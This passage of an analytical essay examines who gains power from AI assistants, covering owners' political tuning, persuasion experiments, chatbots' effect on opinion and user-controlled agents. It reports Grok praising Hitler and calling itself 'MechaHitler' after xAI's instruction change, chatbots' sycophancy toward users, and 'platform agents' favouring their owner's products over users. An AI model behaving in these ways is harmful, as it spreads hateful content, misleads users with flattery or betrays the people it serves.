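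Elon Musk's company xAI provides the clearest case of an owner changing an assistant's politics. The Argument reports that in 2025 xAI told its assistant, Grok, to stop avoiding "politically incorrect" claims and to treat opinions from the media as biased. Within days Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI reversed many of the changes.

Hanania (2026) concludes from this that owners cannot impose their politics on a model and still keep it intelligent enough to be worth using. The episode supports only the narrower claim that a crude change can go wrong in public. Smaller changes seem to have lasted. A *New York Times* analysis found that Grok's answers had moved to the right on government and the economy but still leaned left on social questions. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that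 only Grok had changed significantly as politics in Washington shifted.

Governments can put pressure on the same few companies. In 2025 the White House issued an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on the grounds that ideological bias can distort a model's output. The federal government is a large customer, so companies have a reason to satisfy it. Brookings' results suggest that most had not changed their models' politics to do so, but Brookings warns that such pressure would undermine trust.

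A government could gain more leverage by controlling when companies release their models. It can easily find the handful of companies that train leading models, whereas it can't inspect millions of posts before people publish them. If a three-month delay would make a company lose its lead over a rival, officials might get the changes they wanted without any formal power over the model's answers. This leverage is weakest over open-weight models, because nobody can recall copies people have already downloaded.

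### Who gains from a persuasive machine

Control over an assistant would matter more if the assistant could change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with increasingly skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person trying to persuade them, then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

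AI beat ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. It also beat elite debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters included four world champions, chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

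AI's advantage came from the amount it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and AI did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims a persuader made predicted success better than the accuracy of those claims did, and participants could barely tell when a persuader was giving them false information.

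In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by about 7p compared with an unrelated conversation, while AI increased them by 21p.

These effects mostly faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later. The conversations typically lasted 10 to 14 minutes, and the participants had signed up for paid research. A campaign would struggle to get that much attention from most voters.

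Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways persuasive AI could concentrate power. Power could go to the users with the most money, such as large companies, political campaigns and states, which could replace their professional persuaders with AI. If everyone had equal access, power could instead go to the suppliers, who decide which positions their models will produce arguments for.

If two campaigns use the same model and each could move a voter by ten points, their efforts cancel out. If the supplier then makes the model argue less forcefully for one side, so that it moves voters by only six points, the other side gains four points even though both paid the same price. If the disadvantaged campaign noticed, it could switch to another supplier or an open-weight model. The experiments used models from four companies, so it would currently have several to choose from.

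Cheap persuasion could also spread power. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that it might help small charities and grassroots activists compete with better-funded rivals. A tenants' group that can't afford canvassers might be able to argue its case to the whole town, but only if it could reach people, and platforms would still decide which accounts could send the messages.

### Whether AI returns influence to experts

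Most people ask assistants for information, not to have their minds changed. Williams, who argued that social media democratised public debate, expects these everyday conversations to move influence back to experts. In *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, an essay from March 2026, he calls language models "a technocratising force". In a passage that Roper quotes, he argues that AI companies make money by selling expert-level help, and that partisan or false answers would put their profits and reputations at risk. Hanania adds that assistants are patient and don't condescend, so people who distrust human experts may listen to them.

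For the *Financial Times* article *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, Burn-Murdoch tested chatbots using survey data on Americans' political views and found that every one nudged people away from extreme positions. Grok nudged them towards the centre-right, while OpenAI's GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek nudged them towards the centre-left. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) identifies the survey as the Cooperative Election Study.

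James Rosen-Birch explains in UnHerd (2026) that Burn-Murdoch used language models instead of people as the users in these conversations. Burn-Murdoch then calculated each user's new opinion as 80% of the old one plus 20% of the chatbot's reply. For example, a user who scores 90 on a scale from 0 to 100 and receives a reply that scores 45 moves to 81 (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 45). Under this formula, any chatbot that gives moderate answers will make extreme users more moderate. The analysis is useful evidence of what chatbots tell people with different views, but it assumes that the replies change those people's opinions.

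Rosen-Birch also accuses Burn-Murdoch of ignoring sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. Burn-Murdoch writes that his results hold after accounting for it. But a chatbot may agree less with a simulated user than with a real person who has talked to it for months.

Evidence from real users is more limited. Hanania cites research by Thomas Renault and others on 1.67 million requests for Grok or Perplexity, another AI service, to check claims on X. Republican-leaning accounts were more likely to ask, although both services more often rated Republicans' posts as untrue. This suggests people will consult an assistant that often contradicts their side. The research doesn't show that they believed the answers, and many were asking about somebody else's post.

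Assistants may also add little to what people could already look up. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports an experiment in which people learned about as much from a chatbot as from searching for themselves. It also reports that 9% of British adults eligible to vote said they had used AI chatbots for political information around the July 2024 election, compared with 54% who had used television. That share has probably grown, but Williams's argument depends on voters asking chatbots about the political subjects, such as immigration, on which they hold false beliefs.

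Even if Williams is right about opinions, experts may not gain much themselves. A vaccine researcher's conclusions could reach more people while fewer people visited her institute's website or learned her name. Her findings would gain authority, but an AI company would control how people encountered them and decide whose view to present when experts disagreed. Roper makes a related objection, that the owners of AI companies have simply replaced the owners of the media.

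### An agent that works for its user

An assistant that also acts for its user gives its owner more control than one that only answers questions. Kapoor and colleagues expect people to end up with a single agent that shops, handles messages and finds news for them. They call it a "platform agent" if a platform controls it, and expect it to favour the platform's own products or sellers who pay to be favoured. Someone who liked an Airbnb flat can now sometimes arrange a second stay directly with the owner, but may never learn of that option if a platform agent handles the booking.

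Kapoor and colleagues propose "agent advocates", which would act only for their users and run on the users' devices or in an encrypted private cloud. An agent advocate could collect posts or prices from a platform and show them without the adverts and tracking. A buyer's agent could also deal directly with a seller's, though the two would still need a service to find each other. To make agent advocates possible, Kapoor and colleagues want public access to computing power and independent models, common technical standards, and rules that stop platforms from shutting competitors out.

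Platforms would have strong reasons to block such agents, so the proposal depends heavily on those rules. The weak response when Meta opened WhatsApp to rivals in Europe suggests that legal access may not be enough. Users or somebody else would also have to pay for an agent that earned nothing from advertising.

If agent advocates did become common, they could help people act together, which often takes more time than anyone can spare. The tenant in the earlier example could do little about a rent of £1,080, because moving would cost her more than the increase. But her agent could find 100 others in the same position and organise a joint threat to leave. Replacing them all would cost the letting company £120,000. The threat would work only if enough tenants were willing to carry it out, and the landlords' agents could coordinate too.

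Governments could use agents to depend less on other people. A leader who gives an unlawful order needs officials to carry it out, and some of them may refuse, delay or tell a journalist. If obedient agents did the work, fewer people could refuse. Agents could also search recordings and messages for opponents, a task that once needed large numbers of police. So even if citizens had excellent agents, their government could become harder to resist.

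Some political tasks are also hard to hand over. An agent could tell the council what its user thinks about the bypass, but the user would not hear her neighbours' reasons or have the chance to change her mind. People who lose a vote can accept the result more easily when they understand how the council reached it, which would be harder if hundreds of agents had negotiated it among themselves.

### How far the internet is a precedent

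The internet at first let almost anyone publish, and platforms gained control later as audiences gathered on them. Control of AI has been concentrated from the start, because only a few companies have ever been able to train a leading model. Burn-Murdoch therefore thinks AI may resemble radio and television, which were also expensive to enter and carried the views of a small elite. If he is right, AI never offered the spread of power that the early internet promised, so AI companies have none to reverse.

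AI assistants differ from broadcasters, which sent everyone the same programme, because two people can ask one assistant for opposite arguments. The Argument accepts this but says it makes AI more like the printing press, which produced conflicting books even though a few institutions controlled it. Printing helped Luther challenge the Catholic Church, and it also helped governments keep tax records, standardise their laws and watch what people wrote. If one technology could help both authorities and their challengers, the number of companies controlling AI is not enough to predict who will gain from it.

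Unlike the web, assistants can do work as well as supply information. Internet access often achieved little because people did not look for information or had no time to act on it. The Beijing students ignored foreign news, and the patients in the insurance example did not appeal until an assistant made it easier. This is a good reason to expect more from AI than from the web. But a fisherman who owes money to the only buyer on the beach still has to sell to him, however good his assistant's advice.

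AI has weak network effects, but that may not keep it competitive. Google came to dominate search without strong network effects between users. Scale, defaults and data helped it stay dominant, and all three favour large AI companies too. The best evidence that AI may turn out differently is that Google's share grew as search matured, while ChatGPT has been losing share of users and visits to rivals, though much of that share has gone to Google's Gemini.
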